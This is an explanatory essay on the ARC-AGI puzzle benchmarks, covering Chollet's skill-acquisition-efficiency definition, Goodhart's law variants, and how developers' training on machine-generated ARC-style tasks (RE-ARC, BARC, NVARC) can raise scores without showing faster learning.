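# How the ARC-AGI benchmarks hold up when AI developers aim at them

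## What ARC is and what it means for a test to become a target

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks for artificial intelligence. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that developers use to compare their systems. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, released the first version in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus ("AGI", for artificial general intelligence, came later). In the accompanying paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he designed ARC to measure that. The puzzles involve no language and almost no learned knowledge. People can solve most of them without practice, but programs made little progress for about five years.

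ARC-AGI now has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) is a set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) has harder puzzles in the same format, and ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, maintains all three, runs a yearly competition with cash prizes, and publishes scores for commercial models.

ARC's design depends on the solver meeting each task for the first time. But the better known ARC becomes, the more a developer gains from a high score, and practising for the test may be the easiest way to get one. After such practice, a score may no longer measure what Chollet intended, however high it is.

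### One task, worked by hand

A task in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 consists of a few demonstration pairs and at least one test input. Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that belongs to it. A grid is a rectangle of at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours and programs receive as digits. The solver has to work out what turns input into output, then build the missing output from nothing, including its height and width. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, give two demonstrations as the minimum and three as the median, with two attempts at each test input. (In 2019 Chollet allowed three.)

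Here is an invented task, much smaller than most real ones, with 0 for an empty cell:

```
Demonstration 1        Demonstration 2          Test input

1 0 0                  1 0 2                    0 3 3
0 1 0  ->  1 1         0 0 0  ->  2 2 2         1 0 3  ->  ?
0 0 2                  2 0 2                    1 0 3
```

The first demonstration alone fits many rules, such as keeping the 1s and discarding the rest, or writing the colour of the top-left corner twice. The second demonstration rules out both of these, because its top-left cell is a 1 but its output contains only 2s. The rule that fits both pairs is to find the most common colour and write one cell of it for each time it occurs. In the test input, 3 occurs four times and 1 twice, so the answer is a single row, 3 3 3 3. Neither demonstration contains a 3 or a row of that length, so the solver cannot copy the answer from them.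 ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* explains that only an exact match in shape, colour and position counts as correct, so an answer of 3 3 3 would score nothing.

Solving this task only requires seeing coloured cells as objects against an empty background, counting them, and telling which number is larger. Chollet calls such notions Core Knowledge, a term from developmental psychology for what small children everywhere understand. His list covers objects that persist and affect each other on contact, the pursuit of goals, counting and comparing numbers up to about ten, and elementary geometry such as symmetry or being inside something. ARC's designers assume every test-taker has this knowledge and try to require nothing else. Chollet conceded that psychologists have not settled what knowledge is innate in humans, so the list may be inaccurate.

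ARC-AGI-3 still relies on Core Knowledge but changes most of the rest of the test. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. At each turn the solver sees the current picture and picks an action, such as a key press or a click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the actions do or what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the solver learned in earlier ones. The solver has to gather evidence by acting, whereas a grid puzzle provides all the evidence at the start. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

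### Who sees which tasks

Every version has some tasks that anyone may study and others that the Foundation withholds. ARC Prize explains this division in its official testing policy. Its *ARC-AGI-2* page gives the task counts for that version, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the counts for the games.

| Kind of set | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Who sees the tasks | Which score it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
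| Public | 1,000 training and 120 evaluation tasks | 25 games | Anyone; the grid tasks come with answers | Scores that developers measure and report themselves |
| Semi-private | 120 tasks | 55 games | The Foundation, and outside companies whose models receive the tasks during testing | Verified scores of commercial models; for ARC-AGI-2, also the running standings during a competition |
| Private | 120 tasks | 55 games | A very small number of trusted parties | Final competition scores |

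The semi-private set exists because the Foundation has no copies of commercial models to run on its own computers. It has to send each task through the company's interface, which puts the task on outside servers. ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to retain the data, but it still calls the set only semi-private because it accepts that some tasks may leak over time.

A verified score is one that the Foundation obtained itself on hidden tasks. For instance, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September 2026 that the model scored 62.7% when the Foundation ran it on the semi-private games. Scores that companies measure on the public tasks are unverified, and so, by default, are the results that outside researchers post on the Foundation's Community Leaderboard.

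ARC-AGI-2 has 1,120 public tasks and 240 hidden ones, while ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. Developers now have far less official material to practise on.

### Why the test has to come as a surprise

Chollet's case for secrecy starts with chess. We can safely infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used some general ability to learn it. The inference fails for a chess program because its programmers may have written the skill in directly, in which case its play is evidence of their intelligence. Intelligence tests designed for people have the same problem when machines take them. In the 1960s, Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogy problems like those in such tests. Chollet credits Evans, rather than the program, with solving them.

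Chollet therefore defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill, rather than by the skill it already has. If two systems reach the same level at a range of unfamiliar tasks, the one that started with less built-in knowledge and needed less experience is more intelligent. He calls this ratio of skill gained to knowledge and experience used "skill-acquisition efficiency" and gives a formula for it. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether models that solve ARC tasks can reuse the rules they infer, identifies the demonstrations in ARC as the experience and the transformation rule as the skill.

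That accounting works only if the demonstrations are all the experience the solver has had with the rule. Someone who met "count the colours and write out the most common" last week, with fifty worked examples, will also answer 3 3 3 3. Because the accounting doesn't include those fifty examples, it makes the solver look like a faster learner than it is. Chollet extends the condition to the people who build the system, since they can pass on what they know as code or training data. He calls the resulting standard developer-aware generalization, which means success at tasks that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. Ordinary machine-learning practice is less strict. The test examples are new to the system, but they usually come from the same source as the training examples, and the developers know what kind of examples to expect.

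Even if ARC's hidden tasks stay perfectly secret, a score on them is only an indirect measure of general intelligence, which is what Chollet cares about. The tasks are all grid puzzles, or all small games, and general intelligence is supposed to cover far more. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of artificial general intelligence, objects that a benchmark tied so closely to one class of abstraction puzzle may end up measuring aptitude at that class. Chollet admitted in 2019 that he had not established ARC's validity, meaning that nobody had yet shown how well success on it predicts success at anything else. Every test samples only a small part of what it is meant to measure, and the result can still be informative if the other parts improve along with the sampled one. But ARC scores can also rise without a matching rise in general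 intelligence.

### Goodhart's law, in four variants

Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The best-known version is broader. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart pressure is a short name for this tendency. Chollet described it without using the name. He wrote that once the objective is fixed, developers and training algorithms take whatever shortcuts satisfy it, and he pointed to models that won competitions but were too specialised to use on the real problem.

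Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms covered by Goodhart's Law. In their set-up, a regulator has a goal it cannot observe directly, so it acts on a proxy. For ARC, the goal is skill-acquisition efficiency, the proxy is the score, and the regulator is whoever uses that score to choose or improve systems.

Their simplest variant, *regressional* Goodhart, can arise from chance alone. If the proxy is the goal plus random noise, selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. For ARC, suppose a hundred teams have equally good programs, each with an independent one-in-four chance of solving each of 120 private tasks. Luck would spread their scores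 with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, and the best score would typically be near 35%. The winner would look ten points better than it is, even though no team did anything wrong. On fresh tasks, its score should drop back towards 25%.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Among people who have never seen a grid puzzle, one would expect the quick learners to solve more of them. But if thousands of AI models are ranked by ARC score, a model at the very top may be there because its training data happened to contain millions of grid puzzles. None of the people had comparable practice, and for such a model the score may have little to do with speed of learning. *Embedded Agency* notes that this failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the behaviour changes abruptly.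 More test tasks of the same sort would not reveal it.

In the *causal* variant, the regulator intervenes in a way that changes the proxy without affecting the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking. Similarly, an ARC developer might notice that models that learn rules quickly also tend to copy large grids accurately, and so train her own model to copy grids. Its score would rise, because one wrong cell makes an answer incorrect, but it would infer new rules no faster than before. She may share Chollet's goal, but she has mistaken a skill that accompanies fast rule learning for its cause.

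*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the (possibly legendary) story of the British authorities in colonial India who offered a bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed them. Similarly, an ARC entrant who cares only about the prize money could write a program that generates hundreds of thousands of ARC-like puzzles, then train a model on them until few of the hidden tasks are unfamiliar to it. The Foundation would then be rewarding the model's extensive practice, although it offered the prize to get a system that learns faster.

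These mechanisms often occur together, but they call for different remedies. Testing on new tasks lowers a score that was high by luck, but it does much less to lower the score of an entrant who practised on mass-produced puzzles, if the new tasks are of the same kind.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. ARC's problem is probably mostly the weak kind. A model trained heavily on grid puzzles has no obvious reason to become worse at learning other things, so the harm is mainly to people who take its score as a sign of general ability.

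### Who has reasons to aim at ARC

Prize competitors have the most obvious motive for targeting ARC, which is money. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation in April 2024, and Greg Kamradt is its president. Its competitions run on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, and the 2024 edition offered more than $1 million in prizes. Chollet and colleagues report that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries in 2025, and that the best score on the private set earned $25,000. The best research paper earned twice as much, which suggests that the Foundation does not want entrants to care only about their scores. Even so, the rewards for high scores have grown. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams shared a $150,000 bonus for passing 85% on ARC-AGI-2.

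Some of this pressure is deliberate. ARC had only 1,000 tasks in 2019, and Chollet worried that many of them overlapped enough for an unintelligent method to solve them. He planned public competitions partly to find out, reasoning that competitors would soon discover any shortcut.

The large AI laboratories compete for reputation and customers. In 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC scores in their model cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results. These scores matter enough that after GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI published a post in July 2026, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), arguing that the model could do far better under different settings.

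Some laboratories also donate to the Foundation. ARC Prize states that sponsors get no privileged access to hidden tasks and no say over methods or timing. It also says that staff and board members with a personal interest in a laboratory stay out of decisions about it. An academic panel reviews the policy but not each result, so outsiders have to take part of this on trust.

The winners of ARC Prize 2025 published their code, so other researchers can see how they prepared. But laboratories rarely disclose in full what went into a commercial model's training, and the Foundation cannot check what the model was trained on because it sees only the answers returned through the interface.

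## How prior knowledge and practice can raise a score

If a laboratory doesn't disclose how it trained a model, nobody can work out how intelligent the model is in Chollet's sense, because his definition divides by the preparation. Chollet (2019) wrote that definition as a formula. Without its weights, it is

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

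All three quantities are shares of the information needed to solve a task. Chollet measures information by algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. *Priors* are the share of the solution that the system already holds when it starts on the task, whether a programmer wrote it in or earlier training left it there. *Experience* is the share that then reaches the system as new and relevant information, so repeated or irrelevant examples add little. *Generalization difficulty* is the share still missing after that, which the system has to supply for itself. (Chollet's prose describes it as the share that training explains, but his equation has the share that training leaves unexplained. The equation must be the correct one, since otherwise rote learning would earn the most credit.)

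With the weights put back, and some of Chollet's subscripts left out, the formula is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

T is a task, and the scope is the set of tasks on which someone wants to assess the system. θ is the level of skill that counts as success, and ω is a weight that makes skill at different tasks comparable and reflects how much each task matters to the assessor. C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and p is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system that reaches θ half the time gets roughly half the credit. GD, P and E are generalization difficulty, priors and experience.

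A benchmark score measures only the skill a system reached. It doesn't measure how much prior knowledge and practice the system had, or how much that preparation reduced the generalization the tasks required.

### Equal scores after unequal practice

Suppose two systems each solve 80% of the hidden tasks. System A practised on 400 tasks, the number in ARC's original public training set, and System B practised on four million program-generated tasks. Suppose also that a typical hidden task takes 100 bits of information to solve and that its demonstrations supply 10 of them. A's starting state, including whatever it learned from practice, supplies another 20 bits, while B's supplies 80. These bit counts are invented to illustrate how the formula applies to the two systems.

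| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks | 400 | 4,000,000 |
| Score on hidden tasks | 80% | 80% |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Experience (the demonstrations) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 2.33 | 0.11 |

Under the formula, A is 21 times as intelligent as B. (Counting the failed tasks as zero multiplies both results by 0.8, so the ratio stays the same.) B practised on 10,000 times as many tasks, but its denominator is only three times as large because the formula counts relevant information rather than tasks. A program that generates puzzles can't provide more information about ARC than its author put into it, however long it runs. The other factor of seven comes from the numerator, since B has much less left to work out. If B's practice had covered everything, its intelligence under the formula would be zero, even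 though its leaderboard score would still be 80%.

No one can calculate real values for these quantities. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) points out that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and that changing the language can add a large constant to both the numerator and denominator of a fraction. In his example, a generalization difficulty of 1/100 becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. Even if the language is fixed, no algorithm can compute these lengths or approximate them to within a fixed error. Gurevich concludes that the mathematics can serve Chollet as inspiration but not as a foundation.

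He is right that numbers like "21 times" mean little, but I think the direction of the comparison still holds. If B's preparation includes all of A's and more, then in any fixed language B's priors are at least as large as A's, give or take a small constant.

When two systems prepared in different ways, it can be unclear which one's score gained more from its preparation. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that the technology company trained from scratch on ARC data. By Cognizant's own measurement, the model solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks with two attempts at each, a score similar to those of language models many times its size. Training and answering together took a little over four hours on one graphics processor.

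Chollet's formula counts only the relevant part of a model's preparation, so the small model may not be the more efficient learner. All of its training went into ARC, and its builders designed it around two-dimensional grids. Most of what a large language model reads has nothing to do with coloured cells, but nobody outside the laboratories knows how big the relevant part is. The small model solved about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, which would fit a narrow skill, although ARC-AGI-2 is also harder.

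### New to the builders as well

System B's builders could truthfully reply that the system had never seen the hidden tasks. That would satisfy Chollet's weaker standard, system-centric generalization, but not necessarily his stricter one, developer-aware generalization, which also considers what the builders had encountered.

Suppose a programmer has seen the task about the most common colour and writes a routine that counts colours. The routine will also solve a hidden variant with different colours and a larger grid. Under the system-centric standard, this counts as generalization because the variant is new to the program. But every task is new to a hand-written program, so any success would count. Under the developer-aware standard, the credit belongs to the programmer. The formula includes everything the builders contributed in the system's starting state, so their foresight lowers the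 result both by raising the priors and by reducing what the system still has to work out.

Deciding how new a task has to be is harder. Developers have known since 2019 that ARC tasks are grid puzzles built on Core Knowledge, so a hidden puzzle is a new example of a kind of task they already know. For the games, *ARC-AGI-3* describes a practical test of novelty that resembles Chollet's use of program length. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

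This threshold is lenient. Two games whose 1,000-line solutions share 600 lines would pass, because one program that solves both would need 1,400 lines, only 30% fewer than the 2,000 in two separate programs. The test also compares the games only with each other, not with whatever a laboratory has used for practice.

*ARC-AGI-3* presents the official scores as developer-aware generalization in a new domain, and compares the models to a person who walks into a testing centre with no prior knowledge. The comparison is reasonable for a model whose developers had never heard of the games, but weaker for later models, whose developers can play the 25 public games and read how the scoring works. The Foundation can exclude only systems it knows were built for the benchmark.

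### Chollet's warnings in 2019

Chollet warned that developers can raise a system's skill without making it more intelligent, by giving it more prior knowledge or more experience. A programmer with unlimited time can write a rule for every case, and with unlimited data even a crude program can find the most similar stored example and adapt its answer. He therefore wanted intelligence benchmarks to control how much experience a system brings to the test. They should avoid tasks for which anyone can generate more data at will, and nobody should be able to practise before the test session. ARC only partly met this standard, because a computer can easily generate grid puzzles.

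Chollet also warned against tests whose tasks all come from one fixed program. A developer who reverse-engineers that program can solve every task without any broad ability, so he made most of ARC's tasks by hand. Developers can still write their own programs that imitate the handmade tasks, and this has become a common way to produce training data.

One weakness he listed was that he had no measure of generalization difficulty between ARC's training and evaluation tasks. Without one, nobody could say how far a solver had to go beyond what it had practised, which is the numerator of his formula. He also criticised the scoring as too coarse, since each task counts only as solved or unsolved.

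### What the rules limit

ARC's rules control the last stage of preparation fairly well. Every solver gets the same demonstrations for a given grid puzzle, and developers can't program the answers into their systems unless the hidden test tasks leak.

Other rules limit spending during the test. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Official Testing Policy* caps its own evaluations at $10,000 per run. Outside submissions it agrees to verify have the same cap on running costs and must finish within 12 hours. The Foundation doesn't seem to apply the cap strictly, since ARC Prize reported a cost of $26,000 for GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. Competition entrants face tighter limits. In the 2025 contest, each entry had about $50 worth of computing power, according to ARC Prize's contest page, and no internet access.

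Chollet's denominator counts information and has no term for computation, so it includes none of this spending. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and calls the relationship a key measure of efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000, and treats this cost analysis as support for Chollet's framework. But the analysis compares the cost of answering, not how much preparation each system needed. A well-practised system may be cheaper to run because it has less to work out. A cap on running costs therefore gives developers a reason to do more of the work before the test.

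The rules place almost no restrictions on preparation before the test. The ARC Prize Foundation's policy sets no limit on training data or on the money and computing power developers spend on pre-training. A third-party listing of the 2025 contest says that entrants could use freely available external data and pre-trained models. Faisal reports that the best private score on ARC-AGI-2 rose to 91.25% in the 2026 competition, from 24.03% a year earlier, and that the winning solutions could run offline. Those scores alone don't show how much of the rise came from faster learning and how much from better preparation.

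One rule indirectly addresses preparation by requiring that any commercial interface on the verified leaderboard belong to a company with more than $10 million in monthly revenue. The Foundation reasons that paying customers push such a company to build generally useful models, which discourages overfitting to a benchmark. But a company can build a generally useful model and still train it on a few million grid puzzles.

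*ARC-AGI-3* accepts that dense practice on generated tasks can reduce or remove the need to adapt during the test. If so, keeping the tasks hidden can't replace a limit on practice. The same paper also states that no prior knowledge or learned heuristics help in solving the first version of the benchmark, which comes close to claiming that preparation is useless and that an unlimited training budget would therefore do no harm.

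### Whether people arrive unprepared

One objection is that adults also come to an ARC task with decades of experience looking at objects, counting things and solving problems. If that experience doesn't disqualify the human score, it seems unfair to discount a model's score because of its training.

Chollet's reply relies on Core Knowledge. He built ARC on priors "designed to be as close as possible to innate human priors", so most of what an adult has learned is irrelevant to the tasks, and developers can give a machine the few basic notions they require. The Foundation followed the same idea in its human tests. It tested ARC-AGI-2 on more than 400 people without training and each ARC-AGI-3 game on ten members of the public who had not seen it before.

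The reply is convincing about specialised knowledge, since counting coloured cells requires no chemistry or French and the testers hadn't rehearsed the tasks. It is less convincing about practice. Core Knowledge describes what small children understand, but adults have used those notions for years and may have met many puzzles and video games. One public ARC-AGI-3 game gives the player three lives, a convention familiar from arcade games. Chollet's formula would count such experience for people too, so the human denominator is also unknown, and probably larger than Core Knowledge alone would make it.

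The reply also can't justify unlimited practice by machines, because the comparison is fair only if both sides rely on roughly the same basic knowledge and the same demonstrations. General pre-training on text and images may be a rough counterpart to growing up, but the human testers had done nothing comparable to practising on four million grid puzzles. A model that matches their score after such practice has reached the same skill, but how efficiently it acquires new skills remains unknown.

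## Training on machine-generated ARC-style tasks

ARC-AGI-2 has only 1,000 public training tasks, far fewer than a neural network normally needs. Competitors therefore build synthetic task generators, which are programs or models that produce new ARC-style tasks and their answers. Nguyen and Trinh (2026) note in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* that the highest-scoring systems of 2024 and 2025 trained on generated tasks. Some generators only make new grids for rules that are already public. Others also invent new rules, which is more useful to competitors because every hidden task has its own rule.

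### RE-ARC: new grids for known rules

*Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) presents RE-ARC, a set of handwritten generators, one for each of the 400 public training tasks in ARC-AGI-1. Hodel worked out each task's rule from the original examples, then wrote a Python program, typically about 40 lines long, that returns a new input grid and its output each time it runs.

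For the rule "find the most common colour and write one cell of that colour for each time it occurs", a generator would pick a random height and width, pick some colours, give one colour more cells than the others, scatter the cells over the grid and write out the answer. Hodel tried to vary whatever a rule leaves open. If all the original grids were three cells wide but the rule works at any width, his generator would make wider grids too. Some of the new examples are therefore much harder than the originals.

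Generators like these can produce faulty examples, for instance when one object covers another and hides a cell that should have counted. Each generator therefore has a verifier, a second program that computes the output from the input alone, so that users can discard any example on which the two disagree. For the median task, the code produces about 1,000 verified examples a second. Every generator can make at least 10,000 different examples, so the collection can supply at least four million.

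Hodel reported no solver score. He wanted to let researchers study how many examples a network needs to learn a single rule, and he warned them not to confuse learning one rule with solving different tasks, which he considered much more relevant. RE-ARC contains only rules that were already public, so it can help with a hidden task only to the extent that practice at finding objects or symmetries in one puzzle carries over to the next.

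### BARC: new rules from old ones

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, had a language model invent new rules. Their system, BARC, starts from "seeds", hand-written solutions to public training tasks. Each seed has a description in English, a Python function that applies the rule, and another that generates suitable input grids. They wrote 100 seeds at first and 160 in the end, along with a library of shared routines for jobs such as detecting symmetry.

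The language model then remixes the seeds. It reads several descriptions and writes a new one, which might combine the counting in one puzzle with the reflection in another. Next it receives the code of the seeds most similar to the new description and writes code for the new rule and its inputs. Running that code produces the grids. Because the code computes every output, each task has a definite answer, but Nguyen and Trinh found no reported check that a BARC task's examples are enough to determine its rule.

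Li and colleagues used these tasks to train two solvers from the same small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. One writes a program that turns inputs into outputs, and the other writes the answer grid directly. For each test task they sampled up to 20,000 programs, kept those that reproduced the demonstrations, and used the grid-writing solver if none did. They also used test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples of the task it is about to answer. Together the solvers solved 56.75% of ARC-AGI-1's 400 public evaluation tasks, close to the average person's 60.2%. The full system needed more computing power than the competition allowed, and a cut-down version solved 36.5% of the public evaluation tasks and 19% of the private ones.

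Although BARC's models and people had similar average scores, the models beat people on the fifth of the tasks that people find hardest and did worse than people on the easiest fifth. Li and colleagues suggest that some rules are short in Python but hard for a person to see, and that people have knowledge the task generator doesn't cover. These results are roughly what one would expect if the models had learned the kind of puzzle that is easy to program.

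### NVARC: a model that can only write grids

NVARC won the 2025 competition with a related method. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA had a language model write puzzles and accompanying code. NVARC published 103,000 of these puzzles. According to Nguyen and Trinh, the team trained its model on 3.26 million samples, about 90% of them synthetic. There are far more samples than puzzles because of augmentation, which typically means rotating, reflecting or recolouring a puzzle while keeping its rule.

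The model began as an ordinary language model with 4 billion parameters. The version the team released has a vocabulary of only 16 symbols, including the ten colours and a line break, so it can no longer write sentences. For each hidden task, the software first trains the model on 128 altered copies of that task's demonstrations and then searches for the most likely answer grids. NVIDIA presented the result as a breakthrough in economical "AGI-style reasoning", which overstates how general the model is.

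NVARC solved 24.03% of ARC-AGI-2's private set at $0.20 per task. Chollet and colleagues describe the entry as the 2024 design of another team, the ARChitects, plus heavy use of synthetic data. The ARChitects came second in 2025 with 16.53%, but they had switched to a different type of model, so the 7.5-point gap doesn't measure how much the synthetic data helped.

### How much the generated tasks contribute

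An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one ingredient of a system to see how much it matters. Li and colleagues published several comparisons that vary the synthetic data, with these results on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1:

| Change in the synthetic data | Solver | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writes the descriptions instead of the weaker GPT-4o-mini | Program-writing | 11.07% | 18.78% |
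| Same change | Grid-writing | 13.50% | 15.25% |
| Same change | Both combined | 19.50% | 26.50% |
| 400,000 problems instead of 200,000 | Grid-writing, without test-time training | 19.25% | 29.13% |

The combined score rose by seven points when GPT-4 wrote the descriptions. The seeds and the solvers' design and learning method stayed the same, so the gain came from better practice material. The gain of almost ten points from the larger collection is harder to interpret because that collection also included 100,000 examples from RE-ARC.

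Adding seeds helped much less than adding synthetic problems. Li and colleagues conjecture that each seed introduces a few basic concepts, and that after enough seeds the model has seen nearly all the important ones. If they are right, a modest amount of human work can prepare a model for most ARC tasks.

None of these comparisons removes the synthetic tasks entirely. Nguyen and Trinh instead trained NVARC's released model on more synthetic tasks. They built a program that composes rules from a fixed set of operations, such as selecting an object, transforming its shape and drawing the result. It produced 12,000 rules and 95,993 tasks. They tested the resulting models on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set, under the competition's limits of four graphics processors and twelve hours.

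The released model averaged 28.96%. Further training on 1,920 records of real public tasks raised the average to 31.72%. A model trained on those records and all 95,993 generated tasks scored 28.61%, and using such models alongside the one trained only on real tasks didn't raise the average either. Identical runs differ by about two points, so these results don't prove that the generated tasks did harm, but they show no benefit.

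Training on the extra generated tasks taught NVARC's model to solve such puzzles but did not make it better at real ARC tasks. This does not show that synthetic data is useless, since the model had already trained on millions of synthetic samples. The extra tasks also looked unlike ARC. In about 70% of the example pairs in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks, the output grid has the same shape as the input, compared with only 10% of the generated pairs. The generated grids always contained six colours, and the output was never larger than the input.

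Some systems avoid generated tasks entirely. CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues list among the 2025 award winners, starts from random weights and trains on a single puzzle at a time. It reached 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on official puzzles, with the test answers hidden, and reported 44% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. He tells readers to ignore approaches that use large amounts of synthetic data when they compare data efficiency. Both systems differ from BARC and NVARC in too many ways to work out the effect of generated tasks from the differences in score. They do show that a solver can do fairly well on ARC-AGI-1 without generated tasks, but both scored far below NVARC on ARC-AGI-2.

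### Generate, solve, verify, train

BARC and NVARC used language models to write puzzles, but a model can also produce the reasoning that solves them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple procedure in which a developer asks a model for new tasks of the same kind, has it solve them, checks the solutions and trains it on the reasoning that led to correct ones. The developer then repeats these steps with the improved model. According to the paper, this can scale to millions of tasks.

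The loop depends on a check that is independent of the model's judgement. If a model wrote history essays and graded them itself, its mistakes would go back into its training along with its good work. An ARC answer can be checked by comparing its grid with the correct one, which it must match exactly. When the model writes a new rule as code, running the code produces the correct output, and the developer can hide the code from the model before it tries to solve the puzzle. Comparing two grids takes almost no computation, so the model can attempt each puzzle many times and the developer can discard every failed attempt.

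The check still misses some errors because it tests only the final grid, not the reasoning. In BARC, about 9% of the sampled programs that reproduced all of a task's demonstrations gave the wrong answer on the test input. A generated puzzle may also have an unintended easy solution, which a model may learn in training. Nguyen and Trinh wrote twelve crude solvers, which tried tricks such as cropping the grid or copying a demonstration's output, and these solved 15.7% of the tasks from one of their earlier generators. For their final set, they rejected any task that a crude solver could solve, and any task whose examples also fitted one of the rules they had shortlisted as most similar to the intended one.

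Published systems use parts of the loop. SOAR, which won second place in the 2025 paper awards, trains a language model on its own past searches for solutions. Nguyen and Trinh trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, on 1,036 of its own solutions whose final grids were correct. Its semi-private score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, but most of the gain came from changes to how they ran the model at test time, such as having it write a program after each answer and checking that program on the demonstrations. One small round of self-training is weak evidence about what a laboratory could achieve with millions of tasks.

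### How coverage can hide in a score

The purpose of generating so many tasks is coverage. A hidden task is covered if it resembles something the model practised closely enough that the model has little left to work out. With c as the covered share of the hidden tasks, a simple model of the score is

$$\text{score} = c \times p(\text{practised}) + (1 - c) \times p(\text{new})$$

where p(practised) is the chance of solving a covered task and p(new) the chance of solving one that isn't covered. The following numbers are invented.

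| | c | p(practised) | p(new) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily drilled model | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 80.0% |
| Lightly drilled model | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 79.8% |

These two would tie on a leaderboard, but one would solve about a third of puzzles unlike any they had practised, and the other about three quarters. If a system solves 95% of tasks like those it practised, an overall score of 80% is compatible with any success rate on new kinds of task from 80%, when none of the test tasks resemble practised ones, down to almost zero, when 84% of them do.

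Counting practice puzzles is a poor way to estimate c. Nguyen and Trinh started with 89,600 candidate rules, each with different code, but discarded 29,423 because they behaved like other rules in the set, allowing for rotation and reflection. The finished corpus gave the model practice at many tasks but may have left c for the real hidden set almost unchanged. NVARC's earlier puzzles might also have covered most of what a generator could cover.

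The formula is a simplification in two ways. It divides tasks into practised and new, but real tasks vary in how familiar they are. It also holds p(new) fixed, though practice may raise it if a model that solves a million puzzles gets better at tracking objects or testing a hypothesis. Such a model would be better at unfamiliar grid puzzles, but the million puzzles would still count against it under Chollet's definition.

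### The Foundation's claim about commercial models

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that commercial reasoning models have had this kind of practice. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues said that models were overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 "accidentally or intentionally", but that they couldn't tell which. They called this knowledge overfitting, though domain-specific overfitting is a more descriptive name because the model has prepared for ARC tasks in general rather than for particular hidden tasks. They also said they couldn't measure precisely how much it helps. That spring, *ARC-AGI-3* repeated the claim and named automatically generated tasks as a possible cause.

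A laboratory that gathers public code and data on a large scale could easily train on ARC-style tasks without anyone deciding to target ARC, because Hodel's generators, BARC's problems and NVARC's puzzles are all free to download. There is also evidence of deliberate preparation, though not from the models the Foundation had in mind. NVIDIA has published a dataset called *Nemotron RL ARC AGI v1*, with instructions for a model to solve ARC puzzles by writing Python code. "RL" presumably stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The dataset doesn't show how much such training would raise a model's score.

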